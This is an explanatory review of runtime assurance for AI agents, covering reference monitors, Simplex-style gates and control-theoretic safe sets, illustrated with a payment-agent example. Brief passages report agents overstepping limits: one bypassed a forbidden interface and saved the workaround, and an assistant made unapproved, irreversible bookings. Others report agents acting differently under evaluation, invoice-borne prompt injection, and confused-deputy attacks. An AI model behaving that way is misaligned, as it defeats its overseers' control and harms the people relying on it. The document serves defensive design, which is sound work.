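# Runtime assurance for high-risk AI agents: policies, evidence and rules that limit autonomy

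## Background: agents that act, and checks outside the agent

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and intervening when necessary to maintain stated safety conditions. The idea comes from safety-critical control, where the Simplex pattern lets an unverified controller operate as long as a verified backup can still take over. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software. An independent check between the agent and whatever it can affect allows an action only while certain conditions hold.

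### How an agent's output becomes an effect

A language model does not act on the world by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no persistent state. The model becomes part of an agent when a program around it reads its output and acts on it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and executes a sequence of actions, with the model determining the actions, their order and their number during the run. An agent usually also has a record of earlier steps, some longer-term memory, and tools such as database queries, email, web requests or code execution. Two runs of the same task can take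 different routes, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Suppose a company asks its accounts-payable agent to pay this week's supplier invoices. The model produces a plan, looks up an invoice, and writes a call to the payment tool with an account number and an amount. This call is only text until the surrounding program parses it and passes it to the bank with the company's credentials. The bank then moves the money.

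In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the stages from request to goal, plan, tool call and finished operation, and point out that the finished operation may differ materially from what the user asked for. They use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a system can deny an action before it has an outside effect.

Most tool calls matter little, but some are consequential, meaning that their effects outside the agent can harm someone or are hard to undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that, without approval, had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The stakes were tiny, but a payment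 to the wrong account could similarly harm someone and be hard to undo.

A use is high-risk because of the harm that a fault in such a chain can do. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) notes that a plausible final output can conceal an unauthorized component, stale information or a skipped review earlier in the workflow. It counts a workflow as high-risk if a path with such a hidden fault can materially affect health, legal rights, physical safety, critical operations or access to essential services. The label therefore applies to the use, not the model. Paying invoices is a borderline case. The transfer is always consequential, but a misdirected payment to a stationery supplier is a nuisance, while one that interrupts a hospital's oxygen deliveries affects critical operations.

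*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Anyone who puts a gated agent on a high-risk task has either rejected that advice or concluded that the gate lowers the risk enough, and that conclusion needs evidence.

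### Capability, permission, authority and trust

Capability is what an agent is able to do. If the payment agent can use the company's bank credentials freely, it can send any sum the account will cover. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the presence of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke, not what it is allowed to do.

A permission is an entry in a policy that allows one operation or access, such as calling the payment tool for registered suppliers. Permission for one step does not authorize the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records, and its access to a document does not give it the right to send that document to anyone.

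Authority is what the agent may do now. Zhou and Zhang use the word for the whole range of resources and effects open to a user, agent or service. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, puts more emphasis on timing. He argues that an agent can be capable of an action and hold valid access when current evidence and conditions no longer justify letting it act. His example is a trading agent whose owner tested and approved it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If the market breaks down, the tests no longer cover the situation, even though the model, strategy and credentials have not changed. The agent's authority might then shrink to smaller positions, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. The authority ceiling is the most that the responsible person or organisation will ever let the agent do, whatever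 the evidence.

Trust is an expectation that the agent will behave well, perhaps based on a good record or a high benchmark score. Zabolotnii treats such measurements as useful evidence that by itself neither grants nor withdraws authority. A hypothetical scenario in the agencies' guidance shows what can go wrong when an organisation fails to distinguish between these ideas. The organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the workflow then inherits the agent's privileges, and can modify contracts and approve payments, all actions the agent is permitted to take, without triggering an alert. This pattern is well known in computer security as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider steers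 into misusing its privileges.

Organisations have long given employees broader permissions than they should use on a given day, because employees judge for themselves when to act. Someone who is able and authorised to make a payment may still hold back because the circumstances look odd. Shajari lists professional obligations, supervision, and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation as supports for that restraint. Some of these can be built into software; separation of duties, for example, can become a required second approval. But a clerk's unease about a supplier who changed banks a day before a large invoice has no obvious software equivalent. A model may well flag the same thing, but the company cannot count on it.

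### Why an instruction in the prompt enforces nothing

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads along with each task. Kaptein and colleagues accept that an instruction never to email customer data without approval makes an agent less likely to do so, but they object that no mechanism stops the email if the model produces the tool call to send it anyway.

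An instruction meant to restrain an agent is just another input to the agent's model. Li and colleagues write that the system prompt, the user's request, tool outputs and file contents all reach the same model, which cannot tell them apart. They add that, by default, the model's output runs with the full authority of the user on whose machine it operates. This is a strong way to put it, since developers do try to make models separate instructions from data. Still, a sentence in an invoice claiming that the finance director has already approved it reaches the model through the same channel as the company's own rule. Security researchers call attacks of this kind "prompt injection".

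An agent can also break an instruction without an attacker's involvement. Zabolotnii recounts a case reported by the developers of an open-source agent framework, whose agent found an interface that let it bypass the rules of its task. The agent used the interface even though its instructions explicitly prohibited this, then saved the workaround for reuse. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the agent was able to violate the instruction.

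Checks that run inside the agent's own process share part of the weakness because, as Kaptein and colleagues note, an agent that can write code can write code that bypasses them.

### The reference monitor

The standard way to control an untrusted program is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by the program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported this recommendation from a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried about malicious users who had legitimate access and could run their own programs, so keeping outsiders away would not help.

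Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism, each with its reason:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. (Later writers use the term "complete mediation", and for agents it is an assumption about the whole deployment.)
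- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

He then checked the list against a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would still not have met the requirements, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse.

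Rules in a prompt do worse, meeting none of the three requirements according to Li and colleagues. Outside text can override the rules, nothing forces the model to apply them before a call goes out, and verifying them would require analysing the entire model.

A glossary entry for the *general reference monitor concept* of NIST, the US standards institute, extends the concept beyond its original setting to any mechanism that enforces a constraint. The US catalogue of security controls still has an entry with Anderson's three requirements, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes that entry.

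For an agent, the monitor works on tool calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the cycle in a compact form. Let $s_k$ be the state of the environment, as far as the policy depends on it, and $t_k$ the tool call that the agent proposes at step $k$. The monitor holds the call back and works out the state it would lead to:

$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

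It then applies the policy to $s'_{k+1}$. If the result is "block", the tool doesn't run, the state stays at $s_k$, and the agent receives feedback it can use to try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'_{k+1}$ becomes the current state. The state can include the total paid so far that day, so this kind of monitor can stop a payment that looks harmless by itself but would exceed a daily limit.

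A monitor is only as reliable as its rules and its sources. The system in *Agenra* (2026) blocks calls that violate the installed policy, even when the agent deliberately proposes them, but it cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. A monitor can also follow its lookup rule correctly and still get a wrong address from a compromised directory. In the payment case, the monitor would approve a payment to a thief who had altered the supplier register.

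Engineers usually divide the work between two components. A policy decision point evaluates the request against the rules and returns a decision. A policy enforcement point sits between the request and its effect, and passes the action on or stops it. This division, which the access-control standard XACML formalised, lets one set of rules serve many tools, but it also means that the decision point does not itself control execution. Wu and colleagues state that a decision to allow an action does not establish that execution depends on the decision. Whoever builds the system therefore has to make sure that the bank will not accept a payment that bypasses the enforcement point.

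The location of the enforcement point also matters. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent's trading limit drops while an authorized order waits in a queue. A worker process that treats the earlier authorization as final will execute the order under authority the agent no longer has. An enforcement point next to the broker can check again and refuse the order. Shajari tested such a refusal at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. The test is evidence only that such a check can be built in one domain.

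A gate is a check outside an AI agent that must pass before the agent's action goes out. A gate fails closed if it blocks the action whenever a check fails or returns no result.

### Testing, monitoring and gating

Testing before release helps in deciding whether to deploy an agent and where to set its ceiling, but it cannot establish what the agent will do in a particular run. Kaptein and colleagues point out that when runs differ, there is no single behaviour to verify. Anderson complained more generally that when the "tiger teams" of his day broke into a computer, they revealed a flaw, but when they failed, the system's security remained unknown. Agents may also change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the agencies' guidance mentions.

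Monitoring after the fact, by reading the records of what happened, can reveal patterns across weeks of activity that no single decision would show. But in the procurement scenario above, every action ran under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection is delayed. Even a perfect log does not undo harm that has already happened, such as the gym customer losing their place.

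Gating checks a single action before it takes effect. It is the only one of these activities that can prevent an irreversible mistake in a running task, but it causes delay and some unnecessary refusals. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a database read and an email are each innocuous, but a read of confidential records followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak. A gate that checks each call separately will allow both, so it needs some record of the agent's earlier actions. The gate also has to run before every action. The agencies warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" much later.

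### When the evidence changes mid-task

Zabolotnii argues that benchmarks and audits describe performance, and agent protocols describe permissions and repair, but none of them specifies how observed evidence should change what an agent may do in the middle of a task. He calls this the assurance-transition gap. The gap is narrower than its name may suggest, since Shajari acknowledges that access-control research has dealt with continuous and context-dependent authorization for years. He finds that the link from a particular piece of evidence to the particular authority that depends on it is still missing. This link has to work in both directions, he says, so that authority contracts when evidence lapses and can recover, up to the ceiling, when someone restores the evidence.

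Take the accounts-payable agent again, now with its rules filled in:

- It may pay an invoice of up to 10,000 euros alone.
- Above 10,000 and up to 50,000 euros it needs one reviewer.
- It may not pay an invoice of more than 50,000 euros.
- It may pay out at most 100,000 euros a day.
- Someone must have confirmed the supplier's bank details within the last 24 hours.

An invoice for 18,000 euros arrives. The last confirmation of the supplier's bank details is 30 hours old.

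The agent has the tool and credentials to make the payment, and the amount is within what a reviewer can approve. The confirmation of the bank details expired six hours ago, but nobody has any sign that the details are wrong. The company has to decide whether the agent should stop, wait, or get a new confirmation, and whether a reviewer who is satisfied with the invoice can approve it despite the expired confirmation. It also has to decide whether the lapse affects only this payment or also the others the agent was about to make to that supplier.

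## The Simplex pattern and runtime assurance in control engineering

The company in the payment example has to decide when an unverified component may keep running and when something else must take over. Control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, for factories, aircraft and robots. Because known equations describe how their machines behave, they can often calculate the last moment when a takeover would still work.

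### Origins in factory upgrades

The Simplex pattern began as a way to change software in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a factory's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The improvement required a minor change to the control software. The line manager talked management out of it because the technician who wrote the software had left and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down.

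The usual form of redundancy was to run the same program on several computers and take the majority output. This protects against a broken machine but not against a design error that all of them share. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

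The Simplex pattern drops the requirement that redundant components produce identical outputs. Two components are "analytically redundant" if both satisfy a given set of requirements, even if they differ in other ways. For example, an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks both keep passengers alive, although the masks are only for emergencies. Similarly, an old controller that performs worse than a new one but meets the safety requirements can serve as its backup.

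In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan published a paper on upgrading control systems while they run. Sha set out the general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a small example of the Simplex pattern. Suppose someone has written a very fast sorting program but cannot prove it correct. A system can run it on a copy of the list, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and use a slow, proven program if the check fails or the fast one takes too long. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does. This works because a bad sort leaves the original list unharmed. In a vehicle, the system has to intervene before the damage occurs, because a bad steering command cannot be undone.

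Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe the three parts of the pattern:

- The primary controller does the job well, but without any guarantee of safety.
- The backup controller is simple. Often it can only halt the machine or carry out a few basic manoeuvres.
- The decision module watches the system and determines which of the two is in control.

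The primary can be a human pilot, a neural network or, in principle, an AI agent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the safety mechanism does not depend on how the primary works inside, so engineers can replace the primary without repeating the safety verification. The paper adds that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that designers still need some confidence in the primary.

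Designing the monitor and backup to be independent of the primary controller achieves little if the primary can tamper with them. Neural networks typically run on large operating systems with many third-party libraries, all of which attackers can target. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the neural controller in one virtual machine and the monitor, backup, sensors and actuators in another, on the same chip. They tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. It follows the same principle as Anderson's earlier requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

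### Allowed now and safe from now on

Sha and colleagues divide a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and hazardous states between the two. Hobbs and colleagues define a version of this division precisely enough to compute with.

Let $x$ be the state of the system, for instance its position and speed, and let $u$ be the command to its actuators. The designer writes each safety requirement as a function $\varphi_i(x)$ that must not fall below zero. The allowed set contains every state that meets all the requirements:

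$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \geq 0 \text{ for all } i\}$$

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall, where the only requirement is that the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour still meets that requirement, so it is in the allowed set even though it is going to crash.

The decision module therefore needs a smaller set, the safe set $C_S \subseteq C_A$, which the system can never leave once it is inside, provided that a suitable controller is acting:

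$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \geq t_0$$

This property is called forward invariance. It depends on both the system and its controller, since a set of states may be invariant with the brakes on but not with the throttle open. In the Simplex pattern, the relevant controller is the backup, so $C_S$ consists of states from which the backup can still keep the system within the allowed set. This set is usually smaller than $C_A$ because brakes, engines and control surfaces have limited force.

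Before passing on a command, the decision module tries it out on a model. Let $F(x,u)$ be the state one control period after applying $u$ in state $x$. With $u_{des}$ for the command that the primary wants and $u_b$ for the backup's command, the rule is:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } F(x, u_{des}) \in C_S \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in $C_S$, it stays there whatever the primary commands. The module passes the primary's command only after checking that the next state is in $C_S$. Otherwise it uses the backup, and the next state is in $C_S$ because that set is invariant under the backup. The same argument applies to each later period.

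### When the car has to brake

Let the car travel at 20 m/s and let its brakes slow it by 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}$$

If $d$ is the distance to the wall, the safe set contains the states in which $d \geq v^2/(2b)$. At 20 m/s, the car is safe at 41 m but cannot avoid hitting the wall at 39 m, although both states are in the allowed set.

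But 40 m is too late for the switch if the decision module acts only every 0.5 seconds. Between two decisions the primary may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so the module has to allow for the worst half-second:

1. The car covers $20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.5^2 = 10.375$ m.
2. Its speed rises to $20 + 3 \times 0.5 = 21.5$ m/s.
3. From that speed it needs $21.5^2 / 10 = 46.225$ m to stop.
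4. Together this makes $10.375 + 46.225 = 56.6$ m.

If the car is closer than 56.6 m when the module decides, the module must not let full acceleration through.

If the module checked only whether the car is safe at the moment of decision, it would leave the primary in control at 50 m, where the car has 10 m to spare. After half a second of full acceleration, the car would need 46.2 m to stop and have only 39.6 m left. Even with the brakes fully on from then, it would hit the wall at about 8 m/s.

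The threshold also depends on whether the module can read the primary's command. A primary that is holding its speed travels 10 m in the half-second and then needs 40 m to stop, so a module that reads the command can wait until 50 m to intervene. A module that cannot read the command has to assume full acceleration and intervene at 56.6 m.

### Computing the safe set in advance or on the spot

For the car, a one-line formula describes the safe set. A monitor that checks such a predefined region is called "explicit". Engineers calculate the region offline, so the running system only has to test whether the state lies inside it, which is fast. For a system with many interacting variables, the offline calculation may be intractable, or it may produce a region much smaller than the true safe set, so that the backup takes over long before it has to.

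An implicit monitor has no map of the safe set. It simulates the backup from the state that the primary's command would lead to, and checks two things: the simulated path must stay in the allowed set, and it must end in a small backup set $C_b$ where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. If $\phi^{u_b}(t;x)$ is the state reached after running the backup for time $t$, the safe set is

$$C_S = \{x : \phi^{u_b}(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \in [0,T], \text{ and } \phi^{u_b}(T;x) \in C_b\}$$

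For the car, $C_b$ is standing still in front of the wall. This is a safe state in the full sense, meaning that the system can be left in it without further action and without unacceptable harm. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may use a holding circle, which the aircraft can fly only until its fuel runs out. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses elliptical parking orbits around the target, on which the approaching spacecraft can remain without burning any fuel.

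Simulation is usually more practical for complicated systems, and it handles changing environments better because engineers need only update the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. A simulation checks only a finite number of points, so it can miss a violation between two of them. Designers can use finer steps or tighter constraints to compensate.

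Sometimes engineers have no adequate equations. For their rover, Nesti and colleagues used a "safety envelope" of limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. These limits are reasonable, but choosing them does not prove that the backup can always keep the rover within them.

### Replacing the command or correcting it

The Simplex pattern replaces the primary's command altogether. An active set invariance filter instead looks for the smallest change that makes the command safe:

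$$u_{act} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0$$

Here $h$ is a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly far inside the safe set, only more slowly closer to the boundary, and not at all on the boundary.

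The car shows what this does in practice. Take $h = 2bd - v^2$, which is zero exactly when the remaining distance equals the stopping distance. Since $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ grows at the commanded acceleration $a$, the rate of change is $\dot h = -2v(b + a)$. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = h$, in units of one per second, the constraint becomes

$$a \leq \frac{2bd - v^2}{2v} - b$$

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

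| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 72 m | 3 m/s² (no correction) |
| 60 m | 0 m/s² (hold speed) |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

With this choice of $\alpha$, the filter starts to limit a fully accelerating car at 72 m, well before the switching design intervenes at 56.6 m, but it does so gently. Hobbs and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated both kinds of filter on the same simple system, with the correcting filters slightly more cautious and much smoother. A steeper $\alpha$ would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt.

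The choice between explicit and implicit filters is independent of the choice between switching and correcting, and Dunlap and colleagues compare all four combinations. Only the explicit correcting filter needs no separate backup controller, but Hobbs and colleagues still advise having one in case the optimisation finds no solution.

That advice matters because barrier functions are difficult to construct. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a valid one for a nonlinear system with limited actuators as an open problem. It also points out that conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no permissible command, and that for some systems nobody can bound how long the optimisation will take. The paper has similar reservations about blending, which applies a weighted average of the primary's and backup's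 commands. Two sensible commands can cancel out, as when averaging a swerve to the left with an equal swerve to the right produces a course straight ahead.

### Chatter and latching

A decision module that hands control back as soon as its check passes can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the car is 56 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the primary keeps commanding full acceleration. The module brakes. Half a second later the car is moving at 17.5 m/s with 46.6 m left, full acceleration passes the check again, and the primary gets control back. After another half-second the module has to brake again. Chatter wears out the actuators and makes the ride unpleasant, but it doesn't break the safety guarantee.

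Hobbs and colleagues write that gradual correction eliminates chatter, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of correcting filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the safety constraint on and off. They seem to disagree because they have different conditions in mind, since a filter that responds smoothly to the state can still produce a jittery command if the measured state is jittery.

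In a switching design, the usual remedy is latching, which keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. The condition might be a fixed time, a particular position, or a decision by a human operator who has looked into the problem. A related remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for handing control back than for taking it away.

Dunlap and colleagues arrange latched and unlatched filters in stages to restrict the primary further as the situation gets worse. Plan A is the primary. Plan B is an unlatched filter that intervenes as little as possible and often returns control. Plan C, which might be used when an operator wants to pause and investigate strange behaviour, latches the backup until a specified condition is met. Plan D is also latched and serves only to prevent the complete loss of the spacecraft.

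### Shields and unverified backups

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. Designers can penalize dangerous actions by subtracting reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the right penalty is hard to choose and does not guarantee safety in operation. A shield is a runtime assurance filter around the learning program. It blocks or alters unsafe actions, including during training, when the program has learned little. Researchers are still studying how best to combine a shield with training.

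Black-Box Simplex instead relaxes the requirement that the backup be verified. The backup may be any program that proposes plans. The decision module simulates each proposed plan and accepts it only if the whole path is allowed and ends in the backup set. If the backup later fails to produce a good plan, the system follows the last one that passed. For the car, that stored plan might be "brake at 5 m/s² until standstill". Designers have to verify the checker instead of the backup. The check has to run while the system operates, and Jäger and colleagues see a risk of missed deadlines on small onboard computers. A stored plan can also become unsafe if something moves into its path, unless the model used for the check allowed for that.

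### The F-16 ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex pattern with a human pilot as the primary controller. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor repeatedly shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

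Hobbs and colleagues classify the system as an implicit Simplex design. Its one backup manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. While the pilot flies, the system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one optimised afresh each time. It also matches what pilots learn in training, which made them more willing to trust it.

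The system must not intervene too early either, since pilots sometimes have to fly low. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on when they pulled up, the developers counted an intervention as free of nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the moment at which the manoeuvre would just scrape the ground.

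The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch Auto GCAS off. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This last rule is the opposite of failing closed, because it leaves the pilot in control when Auto GCAS's inputs may be unreliable. The rule makes sense when the primary controller is a trained pilot who is nearly always awake and a wrong manoeuvre could cause a crash. With a less reliable primary controller, it would remove the protection just when nobody could tell whether the system was safe.

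False alarms are also a safety problem, because they can lead people to turn the system off. In a psychological study during the system's development, one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to do so. Lift doors can tolerate far more false alarms, since people can take the stairs if the doors reopen for no reason, but they should almost never fail to detect a person in the way.

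### Certification and ASTM F3269

Commercial aviation requires designers to deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. No realistic amount of test flying could show that a neural network meets this requirement. ASTM F3269, the first runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM, offers an alternative. According to Hobbs and colleagues, most of the verification work goes into the backup controller, the boundary monitor and the decision logic, so an advanced controller that could not pass certification by itself can still fly. The first edition follows the Simplex pattern, and the second also allows other kinds of filter.

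The standard's architecture allows several backups to operate together, for example one against hitting the ground, one against hitting other aircraft and one against entering forbidden airspace. Choosing between them is hard when the aircraft is close to two boundaries at once. If separate modules handle each danger, the decision logic may deal with the ground first and let the aircraft cross into forbidden airspace. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. Whether the modular design is acceptable depends on what is beyond the boundary the aircraft might cross.

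### Premises of the guarantee

The Simplex pattern guarantees that the system stays in the allowed set forever, whatever the primary controller commands, if five conditions hold: the system starts in $C_S$, $F$ predicts the next state correctly, the decision module knows the current state, the backup keeps $C_S$ invariant, and the chosen command takes effect on time. Each of these conditions can fail in practice, and the car example shows how serious the consequences can be.

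The safety guarantee depends on a valid model. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car that accelerates through the half-second from 56.6 m will hit the wall at about 9.6 m/s. Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst value within stated bounds. With 4 m/s² as the worst case, the threshold rises from 56.6 m to about 68.2 m, and the guarantee holds as long as actual conditions stay within those bounds.

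Jäger and colleagues tested how model errors affect runtime assurance on a small delivery robot. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path while they injected faults, such as reversed steering commands. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one control step (50 milliseconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same one-step check, the physical robot strayed more than 5 m in every configuration they tried, and more than 11 m in the worst. A more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise suggested looking ten steps ahead, but this also failed on the physical robot in some configurations. The robot stayed within the limit in all configurations only when the check looked fifteen steps ahead. They found that number by trial and error rather than by proof, and 70 interventions without a violation cannot rule out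 a failure rate of a few per cent.

The next premise is that the state is known. Sha and colleagues stated it in 1995, when they assumed that a plant's states are observable and controllable. If the car's speedometer shows 20 m/s when the true speed is 21 m/s, the threshold should be 61.5 m instead of 56.6 m. Auto GCAS has extra checks for sensor faults because a failed navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Designers also use monitors that check for missing signals, stale readings and implausible values.

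Hobbs and colleagues ask how the safety mechanism itself is checked. Another monitor would also need checking, so defenders of the pattern keep the verified backup and the switching logic simple enough to analyse. Even then, verifying the parts separately may not be enough. Jäger and colleagues used two backup controllers, and with a ten-step look-ahead, each kept the robot within its limit when used alone, but violations occurred when the system could switch between them during a recovery.

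Finally, the switch has to happen in time. If the car's decision module misses a single half-second deadline, the primary can accelerate for a full second, and the threshold rises to 74.4 m. On the delivery robot, decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50 available, but a later decision could take longer than any of the roughly 82,000 measured. Neural networks have much less predictable timing, particularly on graphics processors. Nesti and colleagues therefore run the monitor and backup on a separate real-time system, which can switch to the backup when the neural controller misses its deadline.

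## From controllers to AI agents: which parts of the pattern carry over

A company can treat its payment agent as the unverified primary controller of a Simplex design, and the gate as the decision module. The parts then correspond roughly as follows:

| Part of the pattern | Car heading for a wall | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Driving software | Language model and the program around it |
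| Command | Acceleration | Tool call |
| Decision module | Comparison of distance with stopping distance | Gate that checks the call against a policy |
| Prediction | Equation of motion | Account arithmetic, plus guesses about people |
| Backup | Brakes | Refusal, or a simpler procedure |

If the comparison held throughout, the company would have the Simplex guarantee that no proposal from the agent could lead to an unacceptable outcome. This guarantee requires every command to reach the gate in a form the gate can check. The gate must be able to predict what situation the command would lead to and whether the backup could still handle it. The backup must then keep the situation acceptable for as long as necessary.

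*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes the Simplex pattern as particularly relevant to language-model agents, but calls applying it "non-trivial" and treats how to do so as an open question.

### Language models in charge of machines

The pattern carries over almost entirely when the agent controls a physical machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a primary controller in which a language model helps with perception and planning. A monitor watches the machine, and a verified safe controller can brake, hover or abort. A drone needs the same distance to stop whether a language model or a person chose its course, so the equations from the previous section still apply.

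Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which the system checks in three stages:

1. Before the robot observes anything, the system compares the plan with the instruction and the house rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
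2. It then compares the plan with the current state of the building. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot may not go there, and it must drive slowly in a poorly lit corridor.
3. While the robot moves, the system supervises the motion itself.

If conditions fall outside what the robot is certified for, it gets a more restricted plan, a person takes over, or it goes into a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still.

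Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can certify all three kinds of safety, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They allow that one component could reproduce the three stages internally, so their argument is about when the checks must run. It also shows the limits of the verified controller, which can keep the robot from hitting a bed but won't stop it from carrying water to a patient who must not drink.

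Even the physical guarantee depends on the system perceiving its surroundings correctly. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the system's description of the scene omits a pedestrian, its reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the street. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018. The self-driving car detected a woman walking a bicycle more than five seconds before the impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never determined where she was heading.

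Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guards use no AI, from "unassuredly guarded" ones, whose guards depend on it. An unmanned aircraft that only has to stay within a set volume of airspace can be assuredly guarded, because conventional navigation can detect a violation and conventional guidance can correct it.

### The agent as the primary controller

As with any Simplex design, the company can replace the primary without redesigning the gate. Timing is less strict than in the car, which travels 20 metres for every second its decision module spends computing. A payment call can wait in a queue for an hour, which leaves time for slow checks or a human reviewer, although the facts behind it may change in the meantime.

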